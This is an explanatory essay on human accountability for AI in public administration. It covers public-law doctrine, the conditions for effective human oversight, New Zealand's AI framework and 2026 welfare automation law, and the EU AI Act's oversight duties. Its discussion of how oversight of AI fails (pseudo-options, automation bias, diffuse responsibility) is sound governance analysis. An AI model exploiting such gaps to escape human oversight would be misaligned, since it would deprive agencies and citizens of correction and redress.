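# Human accountability for AI in public administration, and what authority and capability its overseers need

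## What accountability and oversight mean in public administration

Public administration is the everyday work of governments in applying the law to people, such as assessing benefit claims, collecting tax, granting visas and allocating social housing. Agencies have used computers for parts of this work for decades, and many now use artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules that people wrote in full. In the UK, the Home Office has used a tool that gave visa applications a risk rating, and the Department for Work and Pensions has used an algorithm to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Lord Sales, a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, gave both examples in *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers.

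Errors in such systems can deprive people of their rent money or their right to enter a country. Governments therefore commonly require people to oversee the systems and answer for them. New Zealand's framework for AI in its public service, for instance, calls for "accountable humans with appropriate authority and capability at every stage", but does not define those words. Most of them were already used in public law or in research on how people supervise machines.

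### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed defining it narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly stops thousands of payments, and a parliamentary committee (the forum) summons the agency's chief executive (the actor) to explain and defend what happened. The committee questions her and reaches a view, and she may lose her job.

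Bovens insisted on the possibility of consequences because, without it, the actor is only supplying information. He preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because of bodies like ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public agencies. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone or enforce their recommendations, but they can still secure redress, often because parliament puts pressure on the minister.

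The definition distinguishes accountability from transparency and control, which are often mistaken for it. An agency that publishes a description of its algorithm is transparent, and the description may help a forum later, but publishing it does not oblige anyone to justify the agency's conduct. Control is broader than accountability because it includes the orders and budget a minister gives an agency in advance, whereas accountability concerns conduct that has already happened.

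Responsibility also differs from accountability, although French, German, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalents that separate the two words. On most accounts, people are morally responsible for an outcome if they could affect it, knew enough about it and controlled their own actions. A clerk who carelessly approves a false accusation of fraud is responsible for it even if nobody ever asks her about it, while her minister may have to account for the error in parliament without having known of it. Legal liability is narrower still and means that a court can impose a remedy or penalty under a particular legal rule. It is only one of the consequences an actor may face, and sometimes the law rules it out. When Bovens wrote, most European countries exempted public bodies from criminal liability, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted it for both central and local government.

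Forums also have trouble finding the right actor, because many officials handle a policy before it reaches a citizen. Scholars call this the problem of many hands. Bovens described four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, let the person at the top answer for everyone, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or judge each official on his or her own contribution. He thought the last was the most morally adequate, but it requires the forum to work out who did what, which an outsider often cannot do. AI adds more hands, since a supplier may have built the system, a data team adjusted it, a manager bought it and a clerk used it.

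### How an official comes to hold a power to decide

An official needs a legal power before deciding anything about a citizen's rights. The power usually comes from a statute that names its holder, such as a minister or a commissioner, who is known as the statutory decision-maker. Courts in the UK and countries with similar legal systems start from the rule that the decision-maker may not simply hand the decision to someone else, because Parliament chose the decision-maker and expects them to answer for the decision.

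No minister could decide every case personally, so the law allows others to act. A statute may permit delegation, a formal transfer of the power to another office-holder. In Australia, for example, the Commissioner of Taxation has a statutory power to cancel interest on late tax. The Commissioner delegated this power to a Deputy Commissioner, and authorised officers then used it in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

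Under the Carltona principle, by contrast, an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own. The principle takes its name from a 1943 English case, *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works*, in which factory owners challenged a wartime requisition order because an official, not the minister, had signed it. The court rejected the challenge, and Lord Greene set out the principle, reasoning that ministers have far too many functions to attend to each one. Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that the official acts as the minister's "alter ego", so the legal restrictions on delegation do not apply. Lord Greene tied this freedom to the minister's accountability to Parliament, both for what officials do and for giving important work to an official too junior to do it competently.

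The principle holds in Australia, Canada and the UK, but Daly notes in *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law* that a statute can displace it by requiring the minister to act personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court read a Northern Ireland detention order as requiring the Secretary of State to consider the detention himself.

Officials who hold a power also have a duty to use it properly. When a statute leaves an official a choice, lawyers call that choice a discretion, and the rule against fettering discretion forbids the official to close his or her mind in advance. An agency may adopt a general policy and follow it in most cases, provided it stays willing to listen to someone who says the policy should not apply. Officials may also take advice, but they must not let the adviser dictate the result. The barristers' chambers Cornerstone Barristers quotes a judge's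 conclusion about a minister who had fettered himself in this way: "it was not he who made the decision".

### Who decided, when the output came from a machine?

That sentence could describe an official who approves whatever a computer recommends. Sales argued that nobody can assume that Carltona extends to an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person also covers "delegation" to software. Legislators rarely had such systems in mind. An agency must therefore first ask whether it has the legal power to decide in this way. He thought this question was more serious where no person takes part in individual cases than where an official actively decides with a system's help. He suggested that using the system could be lawful if the human decision-maker can show that the oversight was meaningful rather than a token gesture, that he or she had "the authority and competence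 to change the decision", and that he or she considered all the relevant data. Sales hedged these points, and they do not bind any judge because he was speaking outside court.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to rule on whether anyone had made a decision in a case where the only automation was a letter template. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer entered information into a template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter offered to accept $839,115.43, which it described as including interest, and Pintarich paid in full and on time. The tax office later said that the letter was a mistake and that it had never decided to cancel the interest. In 2016 it cancelled only a very small part.

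All three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich because, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, they found that the officer had gone through no mental process of reaching a conclusion and so had made no decision. Justice Kerr dissented. He pointed out that a person can make a decision without any explicit mental engagement, and doubted that the majority's test would suit decisions by automated "intelligent" systems. If courts applied the majority's reasoning to AI, an agency could send out an official-looking answer and later deny that anyone had made a decision. The officer in Pintarich's case had full legal authority to cancel the interest but believed that any sum above $75,000 needed a senior colleague's approval.

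The *Accountability* section of Australian government guidance on AI asks agencies to define, as part of design, how a named decision-maker or the agency itself keeps ultimate responsibility, whether that person can disregard the system's output, and what records will show their reasoning.

### Decision support, automated decisions and the "loop"

Distinguishing two kinds of system makes it easier to say who decided. In decision support, the system advises and an official decides. In automated decision-making, the output takes effect without a person deciding the case. Writers do not use these terms consistently. Sales counted simple computerised aids as automated decision-making, and the Australian Commonwealth Ombudsman's definition of an automated system, quoted in Huggins (2021), covers software that automates "part or all" of a decision process.

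Some systems also have features of both decision support and automated decision-making. An algorithm that selects benefit claims for investigation does not decide anyone's entitlement, so it seems only to support the investigators. But possibly no one decided against investigating the other claims, in which case the selection was automatic for those claimants.

A second set of terms describes the person's role in relation to the AI system. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI defined three in 2019, and *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces its wording. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable. A human "on the loop" can intervene during the system's design and monitors it in operation. A human "in command" oversees the system's overall activity and decides whether, when and how to use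 it. The Spanish government's open-data site, datos.gob.es (2026), defines "in the loop" more strictly, requiring a person to validate or correct each suggestion before anything happens.

Being able to intervene is a weaker check than having to. If the person does nothing, the decision still goes out with a human on the loop, but not with a human in the loop in the strict sense. Neither term implies that the person is good at the job or has time to do it. *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion article in the US government technology outlet FedScoop, makes that complaint and adds that someone must also have the power to suspend the system.

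### Where an overseer can sit

An overseer is any person whose job includes watching an AI system or its outputs and stepping in when necessary. Overseers can work in four places.

The case reviewer works closest to the citizen and looks at individual outputs before or after they take effect. The reviewer may be able to override an output, replacing it with a human decision in that case. The system owner answers for one AI use as a whole, including whether it runs at all, and needs to look at totals, because a rising error rate or a group of claimants flagged too often will rarely show up in a single file. A senior official above the owner, such as a chief executive or minister, decides whether the agency should use AI for this kind of work, provides staff and money, and answers for the agency in public. The statutory decision-maker may be any of these people, depending on the statute.

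Ombudsmen, auditors and courts are forums in Bovens's sense that sit outside the agency. They usually become involved after the harm has occurred, and there are limits on what they can examine. In UK judicial review, judges normally consider whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was right on the merits, and they ordinarily hear no witnesses and order no disclosure of documents. Sales expects that courts will have to relax these practices and accept more expert evidence to understand how a system works.

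In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly divide oversight into real-time work on single outputs, systemic work on patterns over days or weeks, and compliance work that enforces legal and contractual duties. They stress that someone has to assign these roles deliberately. When they documented the oversight of a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them.

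### Four conditions for effective oversight

Occupying one of these places does not make a person an effective overseer. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treated reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They proposed that overseers are effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. To illustrate all four, suppose a benefits clerk reviews the output of a system that compares claimants' declared income with tax records and recommends stopping payments where the figures disagree.

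**Causal power** is the power to make enough difference to the relevant part of the world, here the payment. The clerk has it if, when she rejects a recommendation, the claimant continues to receive money. She lacks it if she can only watch, or if she has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, such as a "reject" button that does not work or an option to reject that her workplace ignores by default. How much power is enough depends on the setting. For a tool that ranks university applicants, Sterz and colleagues suggest that being able to disregard the output and report problems to the supplier might be enough.

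**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation. The clerk needs to see the records behind the recommendation and know the benefit rules. She also needs to know where the system tends to go wrong, perhaps by treating a one-off bonus as monthly pay, and what will happen if she rejects its advice. She does not need to understand the software completely.

**Self-control** means that she can choose any course of action open to her and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does work so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, is partly a threat to self-control, though Sterz and colleagues also classify it as a threat to knowledge and to intentions. They note that it is more likely when a system performs well, because checking then seems a waste of effort. If the first five hundred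 recommendations the clerk receives are sound, she may barely glance at the next one. They describe the experimental findings on human oversight as mixed.

**Fitting intentions** are aims that suit the role. The clerk must want to prevent wrongful stops while giving due weight to other interests, including the agency's. A clerk with a grudge against certain claimants fails this condition, but so may a conscientious one whose manager rewards her for stopping payments. Accountability may make her more careful, because she has to explain herself. But if she must file a report every time she overrides the system and never when she agrees with it, she may let through recommendations she believes are wrong.

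Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so that an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. It follows that a clerk who cannot keep a payment going, or cannot see why the system recommended stopping it, is not morally responsible for the error, though her agency may still name her as the accountable person. Gaube and colleagues warn of this arrangement, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so. Overseers seem to notice when they lack the means. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and perceived a weaker link between their own actions and a drone crash than participants who had one. The experiment shows how people felt in a setting very different from a benefits office, and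 it does not settle who deserves blame.

The four conditions do not specify how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately left "sufficient" and "fitting" vague because a factory robot and a benefits system have different requirements. They also leave open how much effectiveness a given context requires, which they call an important question. New Zealand's word "appropriate" does not specify how much is enough either.

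Still, the conditions help to separate authority from capability. Authority is the formal and practical power to depart from an output, stop a system or change it, and it corresponds to causal power. Capability is the knowledge, skill, information, time and tools that an overseer needs to notice errors and act on them, so it includes epistemic access and much of self-control. Gaube and colleagues list authority as one part of capability, but an overseer can have authority without the knowledge to use it, like the tax officer who could cancel the interest and did not know it. Intentions are part of neither, and depend heavily on what the agency rewards and who will ask questions afterwards. So there are three separate questions to ask about a law, a system or a failure: what the overseer was allowed to do, what they were able to do, and who answered for the result, and to whom.

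## New Zealand: where the wording comes from

New Zealand's phrase comes from the *Public Service AI Framework*, a short set of principles the government issued in January 2025 for agencies that use AI. The last of its five principles, on accountability, calls for "oversight by accountable humans with appropriate authority and capability at every stage" of AI use. This oversight should include applying the relevant rules, reporting, auditing "and/or" independent reviews. Agencies should also keep their AI capabilities up to date so that they understand the systems and their limitations.

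The Government drew on the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. New Zealand's Cabinet had already agreed to promote these principles. The OECD's accountability principle makes the people and organisations that develop or run an AI system answerable for its proper functioning, according to their role and the context. It does not require overseers to have authority or capability, so the New Zealand wording is more demanding on this point.

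### What the words leave open

The Framework's examples of oversight are mostly things an organisation does from time to time. An agency that audited its benefits system once a year could claim to follow the accountability principle even if nobody ever looked at an individual case. Under the principle on human-centred values, agencies also need to provide human oversight throughout a system's life, but that principle does not specify what overseers should do either.

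"Accountable humans" could mean a clerk, a system owner or a chief executive. A clerk may be able to correct one payment but usually cannot switch off the system. A chief executive can, but will rarely see individual payments. Accountability in Bovens's sense also needs a forum. Auditors or independent reviewers could serve as one, but the Framework does not specify who would receive their findings or what would happen next.

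The Framework does not say who decides what counts as "appropriate" authority and capability. In practice, the agency that wants to use the system will usually decide this for its own staff. The Framework also does not set different levels for different uses, so the same wording covers a tool that summarises meetings and one that stops benefits. Canada's directive on automated decisions, by contrast, sets stricter requirements as the possible impact on people increases.

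The wording does not explain authority, which might mean the power to reject one output, to suspend a system, or only to report a concern to a manager. Capability gets slightly more attention, but the sentence about keeping up with technology concerns the agency as a whole. An agency could employ excellent data scientists while its case reviewers lack the capability to oversee its systems because they have ten seconds per file and no access to the underlying records.

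"At every stage" most naturally refers to the stages of a system's life, since the Framework covers development, deployment and use. On that reading, an agency needs overseers when it designs or buys a system, when it tests it, and when the system is handling cases. One person can hardly do all of this, so the plural "humans" matters. A stricter reading, in which a person must oversee every stage of each decision, would rule out automated decision-making altogether. The Government cannot have meant this, because it has since widened the use of automated decisions in welfare.

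The Framework is not binding and "encourages" agencies to align with it, so they do not have to follow any particular reading of it. The New Zealand Government kept that position when it updated the page to reflect the national AI strategy it launched in July 2025.

### The generative AI guidance

In its guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images, the New Zealand Government similarly tells agencies always to involve accountable humans in using these systems and their outputs. It says decision-makers should have "the necessary authority and skills to make informed choices".

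This is a little more definite than the Framework. "Necessary" implies a minimum, and the rest of the phrase gives the purpose for judging it. A manager who could not tell whether an AI summary of public submissions had left out an objection would lack the skills to make an informed choice about relying on it. But the sentence is about people who make decisions, which may exclude an overseer who only checks outputs. It also leaves out whether the person can act on their choice when a superior or a deadline puts pressure on them to do otherwise.

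The guidance is more specific about senior staff, recommending that each agency designate a senior official, such as its chief risk officer, to coordinate teams, manage risk and set the agency's rules. Managers accountable for generative AI must be able to explain how and why the agency uses it and what influenced their decisions. In a worked example, the official reviews a proposal, recognises a likely privacy breach with potentially major consequences, and asks staff for a privacy assessment, mitigations and internal testing before the project goes ahead. The official has authority over whether and how the system starts. The example ends before the system runs, so it does not show who could stop it later.

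### The Algorithm Charter and the impact assessment toolkit

New Zealand had tried to settle some of this in 2020, when the Government published the Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand, which agencies could choose to sign. Under its commitment to human oversight, signatories nominate a contact point for public inquiries, provide a channel for challenging decisions that algorithms inform, and explain the role of humans in those decisions. These duties help citizens find someone to complain to, but they do not require that person to have the power or knowledge to fix the problem.

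The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the Charter in 2021, after its first year. It supported the overall intent and approach but found that agencies had trouble putting the commitments into practice, and that their public reporting on algorithms was "fragmented and incomplete". The possibilities it raised included an oversight body, an annually updated register of algorithms, and detailed technical resources for ensuring human oversight of outputs.

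johnielb, an individual who has published an assessment of the Government's AI guidance, sorted the review's suggestions into seven groups and looked for evidence of progress. Two groups were complete, two had advanced mainly because of work outside the lead agencies, and three showed no publicly available progress. The oversight body was in the last group. The Government Chief Digital Officer, who leads the public service's AI work, has appointed a panel of expert advisers, but the panel has no oversight powers. The same office has committed to a central AI register by 2027.

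One of the completed suggestions led to the algorithm impact assessment toolkit, which the Government released in December 2023. An agency first completes a short threshold assessment, which helps it work out whether its system could materially affect people and so falls under the Charter. If it does, the agency completes a full impact assessment, a structured record of what could go wrong and what the agency will do about it. This record could later show a forum what the system owner knew before launch.

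However, agencies have published almost none of this material. According to johnielb, no agency had published a full algorithm impact assessment in the toolkit's first two years, and agencies that adopted AI tools had carried out only privacy impact assessments. In December 2025 johnielb also searched each signatory's website for the word "algorithm" and found just one agency-wide list of systems, from the Ministry of Justice. This is one person's search, and it would miss assessments that agencies completed but did not publish, or released only on request. Still, outsiders usually have to make a formal request to learn which algorithms a New Zealand agency uses and who oversees them.

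### The case for relying on existing law

The Government's AI rules are voluntary because Cabinet agreed to what it calls a light-touch, proportionate and risk-based approach, reasoning that existing law already provides some guardrails. It would consider new rules only to unlock innovation or deal with acute risks, and it prefers using existing mechanisms to writing a standalone AI Act. The Framework lists the laws that already apply, including the Privacy Act, the Human Rights Act, the Bill of Rights Act and the Official Information Act, which lets people request government documents.

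I find part of this argument persuasive as it applies to public agencies, because public law already binds them whatever tools they use.

Before 2026, for instance, existing law limited what the Ministry of Social Development (MSD), which pays welfare benefits, could automate, even without an AI Act. According to the explanatory note to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, the Social Security Act gave MSD discretionary powers, so automating some further processes would require a change in the law.

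The existing laws are weak here because they were not written to describe a competent overseer. They can make a decision unlawful and let a citizen ask for documents or a remedy, but none specifies how much time or training a reviewer should have. Two events in 2026 show what agencies do with that freedom. In one, Parliament legislated, and in the other, a ministry decided not to write a policy.

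### The 2026 welfare automation law

The leadership of the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) first approved an internal standard for automated decisions in 2022, according to the ministry's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system*. In 2023 Parliament added provisions on automation to the Social Security Act, but only for the treatment of some child support payments. When a later bill proposed to widen them, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025) recommended that MSD's standard be reviewed first, to make sure its safeguards suited the expanded use.

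The 2026 Bill went much further. As introduced, it removed the list of matters that MSD could automate and let the ministry approve an automated system "to make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under any legislation it administers. It also covered welfare programmes that exist outside legislation. Parliament passed the Bill under urgency on 29 May. Crimp explained in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* that this procedure skips the select committee stage and its public consultation. The Bill received royal assent on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament.

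News reports described the law as allowing AI to make benefit decisions, but MSD replied that the changes would not involve generative AI (1News, *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions*, 2026). The uses announced so far are simple. A New Zealand Gazette notice of 1 July covers yearly reviews of two benefits for people who care for children, the Orphan's Benefit and the Unsupported Child's Benefit. The system continues the payment if the caregiver confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the caregiver does not respond by the deadline. But MSD's standard defines automation to include machine learning as well as fixed rules like these.

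The Bill places its oversight duties on MSD as an organisation. MSD must keep an approved standard in force and consult the Privacy Commissioner, the Human Rights Commission and anyone else it considers appropriate before changing it. The standard must address seven topics, including "human oversight". The clause does not specify who the overseers should be, what they may do or what they should know, so MSD decides these matters for its own systems.

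MSD's answers are in the updated standard, which the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) published on 7 May, three weeks before the Bill passed. The standard creates the role of Business Owner, the person accountable for an automated process at any given time, which corresponds to the system owner. The Business Owner and the owner of the standard must both approve each automated decision, and the Business Owner must accept any remaining risk of bias, fraud or legal challenge. MSD must tell everyone affected by an automated decision who is accountable for it and how to challenge it.

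This is better than an unnamed "accountable human", but accepting a risk is a strange form of accountability when someone else suffers the harm. If monitoring finds a fault, MSD must either correct it as soon as practicable, with the Business Owner accepting the risks in the meantime, or add "substantial human involvement". The standard does not define that phrase or require the Business Owner to switch off the system while the fault remains.

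The case reviewer becomes involved only after a citizen objects. The earlier version of the standard, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2023), required only that the review of a challenged decision not be automated. The 2026 version requires human decision-makers, a process "empowered to correct a decision", and the power to look beyond the details of the automated step. These changes give reviewers more authority, but the standard sets no requirements for their capability, such as training, time or access to records.

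Suppose a caregiver posts her reply on time and MSD loses it. The system suspends her payment without anyone checking. A person with the power to restore the payment looks at her case only after she notices, finds the right channel and objects. If nothing changes within eight weeks, MSD must cancel the benefit. She can also go to a benefits review committee, an appeal authority and finally the courts.

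The Bill requires MSD to suspend the benefit when the beneficiary fails to respond, so the Government could fairly reply that the machine only does what a clerk would have had to do. But a clerk might notice that something was odd and telephone her. The Bill does require staff to consider some cases before a payment continues if the state might be paying too much, such as when a claimant has reported no change in income for three years. It doesn't require them to consider a case before suspending a benefit because the claimant failed to respond.

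Louise Upston, the Minister for Social Development and Employment, said in a New Zealand Government (2026) statement that MSD would automate only straightforward decisions that need no discretion, and that this would free case managers to spend more time with clients. This is a promise about how MSD will use the power, but the Bill refers to "any decision", and MSD's standard explicitly allows discretionary decisions to be automated if someone identifies the legal risks and the Business Owner accepts those that remain.

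The Ministry of Social Development's (MSD) disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), reports that the Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about a general power to automate. The committee that advises the Government on the design of legislation had also warned of the risks of such a power, and MSD says it strengthened oversight in response. MSD did no targeted consultation with Māori, who are overrepresented in the welfare system, and relied on its standard to prevent discrimination against them. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) reports that the Human Rights Commission warned that skipping the select committee removed a critical chance to test whether the safeguards protect people's rights.

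The Ministry of Social Development (MSD) standard also applies only to MSD. In a briefing, MSD (2025) said it had no mandate to lead a cross-government approach to automated decisions, though it would support one. Citizens may therefore have weaker protection when another agency automates their cases, or none beyond the general law.

### A ministry that dropped its AI policy

The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), which has been closely involved in the national AI strategy, abandoned its own AI policy, according to *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* (Pennington, 2026). In about May 2025, a new internal AI Council had told the ministry to write a policy on responsible use, and a working group from six units, including legal, ethics and privacy, worked on one. Staff and their union made almost 90 submissions, raising concerns about risk assessment,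 approvals, training and Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should control data about themselves.

In March 2026 MBIE stopped work on the policy without telling its staff. It wanted to "normalise" the use of AI and manage it through the oversight it already had for other technology. This applied Cabinet's argument for existing mechanisms to a single ministry. The argument has some merit, since a separate policy can go unread. But staff had asked who would assess risks and what training they would get, and dropping the policy left both questions unanswered.

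In the same month, MBIE ran a trial in which seven people used Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, to draft replies to letters sent to ministers. Staff then checked the drafts. The assessment, a joint study with Victoria University, found significant efficiency gains, but also that the AI sometimes invented material, strayed outside the minister's portfolio or used the wrong tone. Most staff accepted the first draft or made only minor edits, which the assessment said increased the risk of errors getting through. But it also relied on the "current robust human review step" to keep that risk low.

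Both statements could be true if the drafts were mostly good or if a second reviewer caught the mistakes. The trial had seven participants, too few to show how often either happened. Making few edits does not prove careless reviewing, because a good draft needs few changes. To find out whether the review was robust, MBIE would have needed to know how many errors the drafts contained and how many the reviewers missed.

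The assessment did propose one concrete rule about capability, under which new staff would not use AI for their first six months so that they could learn the work. More experienced staff would use it on increasingly complex letters, up to the point where they would have to consult a subject expert first. This ties permission to use the tool to the knowledge needed to check it, which neither the Framework nor MSD's standard does. The assessment also recommended extending AI to "all common processes" within 12 to 24 months, with briefings and Cabinet papers as possible later uses. MBIE told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that these were not its recommendations and did not say whether it had accepted them. It has since begun testing AI agents, which carry out several steps with less human direction, on ministerial letters.

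The public learned of all this through the Official Information Act, so one of the existing laws the Government relies on did work, although MBIE took more than 100 working days to respond, about five times longer than it should have. Meanwhile the Government has been planning to cut almost 9,000 public sector jobs, largely through greater use of AI. The Public Service Association, the union that had commented on the abandoned policy, objected that the trial had shown AI works only when trained staff check every word, and that an agency cannot dismiss thousands of experienced people and expect a chatbot to replace them.

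## The EU AI Act: competence, training, authority and support

Article 26(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires public authorities to assign oversight of high-risk AI systems to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act entered into force in August 2024, but this duty does not apply until December 2027. In New Zealand, when staff at the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment asked what training they would get to use AI, no rule required the ministry to provide any.

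The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or commissions it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system, and in public administration is usually an agency or a municipality. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign people to do so. An agency that develops its own system must do both.

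### Which public-sector uses are high-risk

These duties apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists most of those used in the public sector, including systems that authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also covers systems that decide school admissions, rank job applicants, examine asylum and visa applications, assess the reliability of evidence for the police, or help judges interpret facts and law. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device, which is more relevant to public hospitals than to benefits offices.

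A listed system is exempt from the duties if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents by type. The provider therefore makes the first judgement on whether its customers need a qualified overseer. It must document its risk assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept this arrangement but simplified the related registration. Systems that profile individuals cannot use the exemption, so a program that scores claimants on their personal circumstances remains high-risk.

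### What the provider must build

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. A screen that shows the records behind each recommendation would be a built-in measure, and a limit on how many hours a reviewer works without a break would be one for the deployer.

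The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Three concern capability: understanding the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies, remaining aware of automation bias, and interpreting the output correctly. If a system gives a claim a risk score of 80, for example, the overseer needs to know whether that means an 80% chance of an error or only a place near the top of a ranking.

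The other two concern authority. In any particular situation, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 can secure only part of this authority. A supplier can install a stop button, but the agency decides whether a caseworker may press it without asking a manager. The Act therefore also requires authority in Article 26(2), which applies to the agency.

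### Two people for remote biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means recognising people, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces, voices or other physical traits with a database. For these systems, the provider's measures must ensure that the deployer takes no action on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. These people need "the necessary competence, training and authority". Article 26(2) uses almost the same words but adds "support".

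The Act requires the extra check because an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. Recital 73, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website), allows the two verifiers to come from one organisation or several and to include the person operating the system. An officer who runs a search can therefore be one of the two, and Article 14 does not require the agency to hide the first person's answer from the second.

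The requirement also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, wherever EU or national law considers the second check disproportionate. The uses listed in the European Commission's *Biometrics* include software that searches audiovisual archives for selected people, such as public figures. An archive could therefore need two people to confirm that a politician appears in old footage, while a border agency in the same country needs only one to confirm a match against a traveller, even though a wrong match would usually do far more harm to the traveller.

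### What the public authority must do

The Act does not define competence, training, authority or support, so an agency must judge from the task how much of each is needed. "Support" has no counterpart in the New Zealand wording. It could plausibly cover time, tools, expert help and managers who back a reviewer's decisions. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it implements oversight (Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*).

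Suppose a municipality buys a system that assesses applications for social assistance and recommends whether to grant them. Annex III covers this use. The municipality assigns oversight to Marta, a caseworker who has twelve years of experience in benefits law but has never worked with AI.

| Matter | What the Act settles | What it leaves to the municipality |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Marta must have the competence that overseeing this system requires | Whether twelve years of casework is enough, and who judges that |
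| Training | She must have the necessary training | How long it lasts, what it covers and whether she has to pass a test |
| Authority | The system must let her override a recommendation or stop the system, and she must have the necessary authority | Whether she needs a manager's approval to do either |
| Support | She must have the necessary support | How many cases she handles a day, which records she can open and whom she can ask for help |
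| Form of oversight | People must be able to oversee the system while it is in use | Whether she reviews every recommendation, a sample or only monthly totals |

The choice in the last row affects applicants most. The Act requires human oversight of the system but doesn't require a person to review every output. If Marta looks only at monthly totals, the municipality could refuse an application that no official has read. Whether it may do so depends partly on other laws. For example, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

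Article 26 requires deployers to follow the supplier's instructions, which narrows these choices and can let a software company decide what the legislature left open. If the instructions specify that a person must review every refusal, for example, the municipality has to arrange it.

The municipality must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if the municipality has reason to think that using it as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The duty to suspend falls on the municipality, not on Marta personally. If she notices that the system keeps refusing applicants whose income varies from month to month, she can override those refusals one by one, but the Act does not specify how her discovery should reach someone who can switch the system off.

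### Describing oversight in the impact assessment

Before using the system for the first time, the municipality must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists the assessment's six parts, which include the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, and what the municipality will do if that harm occurs, including its complaint arrangements. The fifth part describes how the municipality will implement human oversight, "according to the instructions for use". The municipality must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

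A sentence such as "a trained caseworker reviews all refusals" might be enough for the fifth part of the assessment. Article 27 does not require the municipality to state the caseworker's qualifications, how long she spends on each file or how many errors she catches. But the assessment does commit the municipality to an account of its oversight before anything goes wrong, and an ombudsman or court could later compare that account with what Marta actually did.

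Since the Omnibus, a deployer can meet some of these obligations by cross-referring to its data protection impact assessment or copying parts of it, so a municipality doesn't have to write the same description twice. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, warned that this shortcut could narrow the assessment to data protection risks. The concern is reasonable for benefits, since a system can handle personal data lawfully and still refuse people who qualify.

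### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 of the Act concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way. It covers AI systems in general, including those that are not high-risk, and has applied since February 2025. Originally it obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI literate. Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and do not have to guarantee any specific level in any individual.

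The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on organisations, particularly smaller enterprises. It argued that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law provides for sanctions. The burden argument is weaker for a national benefits agency than for a small firm, but the new wording applies equally to both.

For Marta, the change will matter less once Article 26(2) applies, because she must then have the necessary competence and training, whatever Article 4 requires. It matters more for officials who use systems outside the high-risk list, such as a tool that summarises letters from the public. Their employers have no duty under the Act to ensure they meet any particular standard of competence.

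### Guidelines, standards and dates

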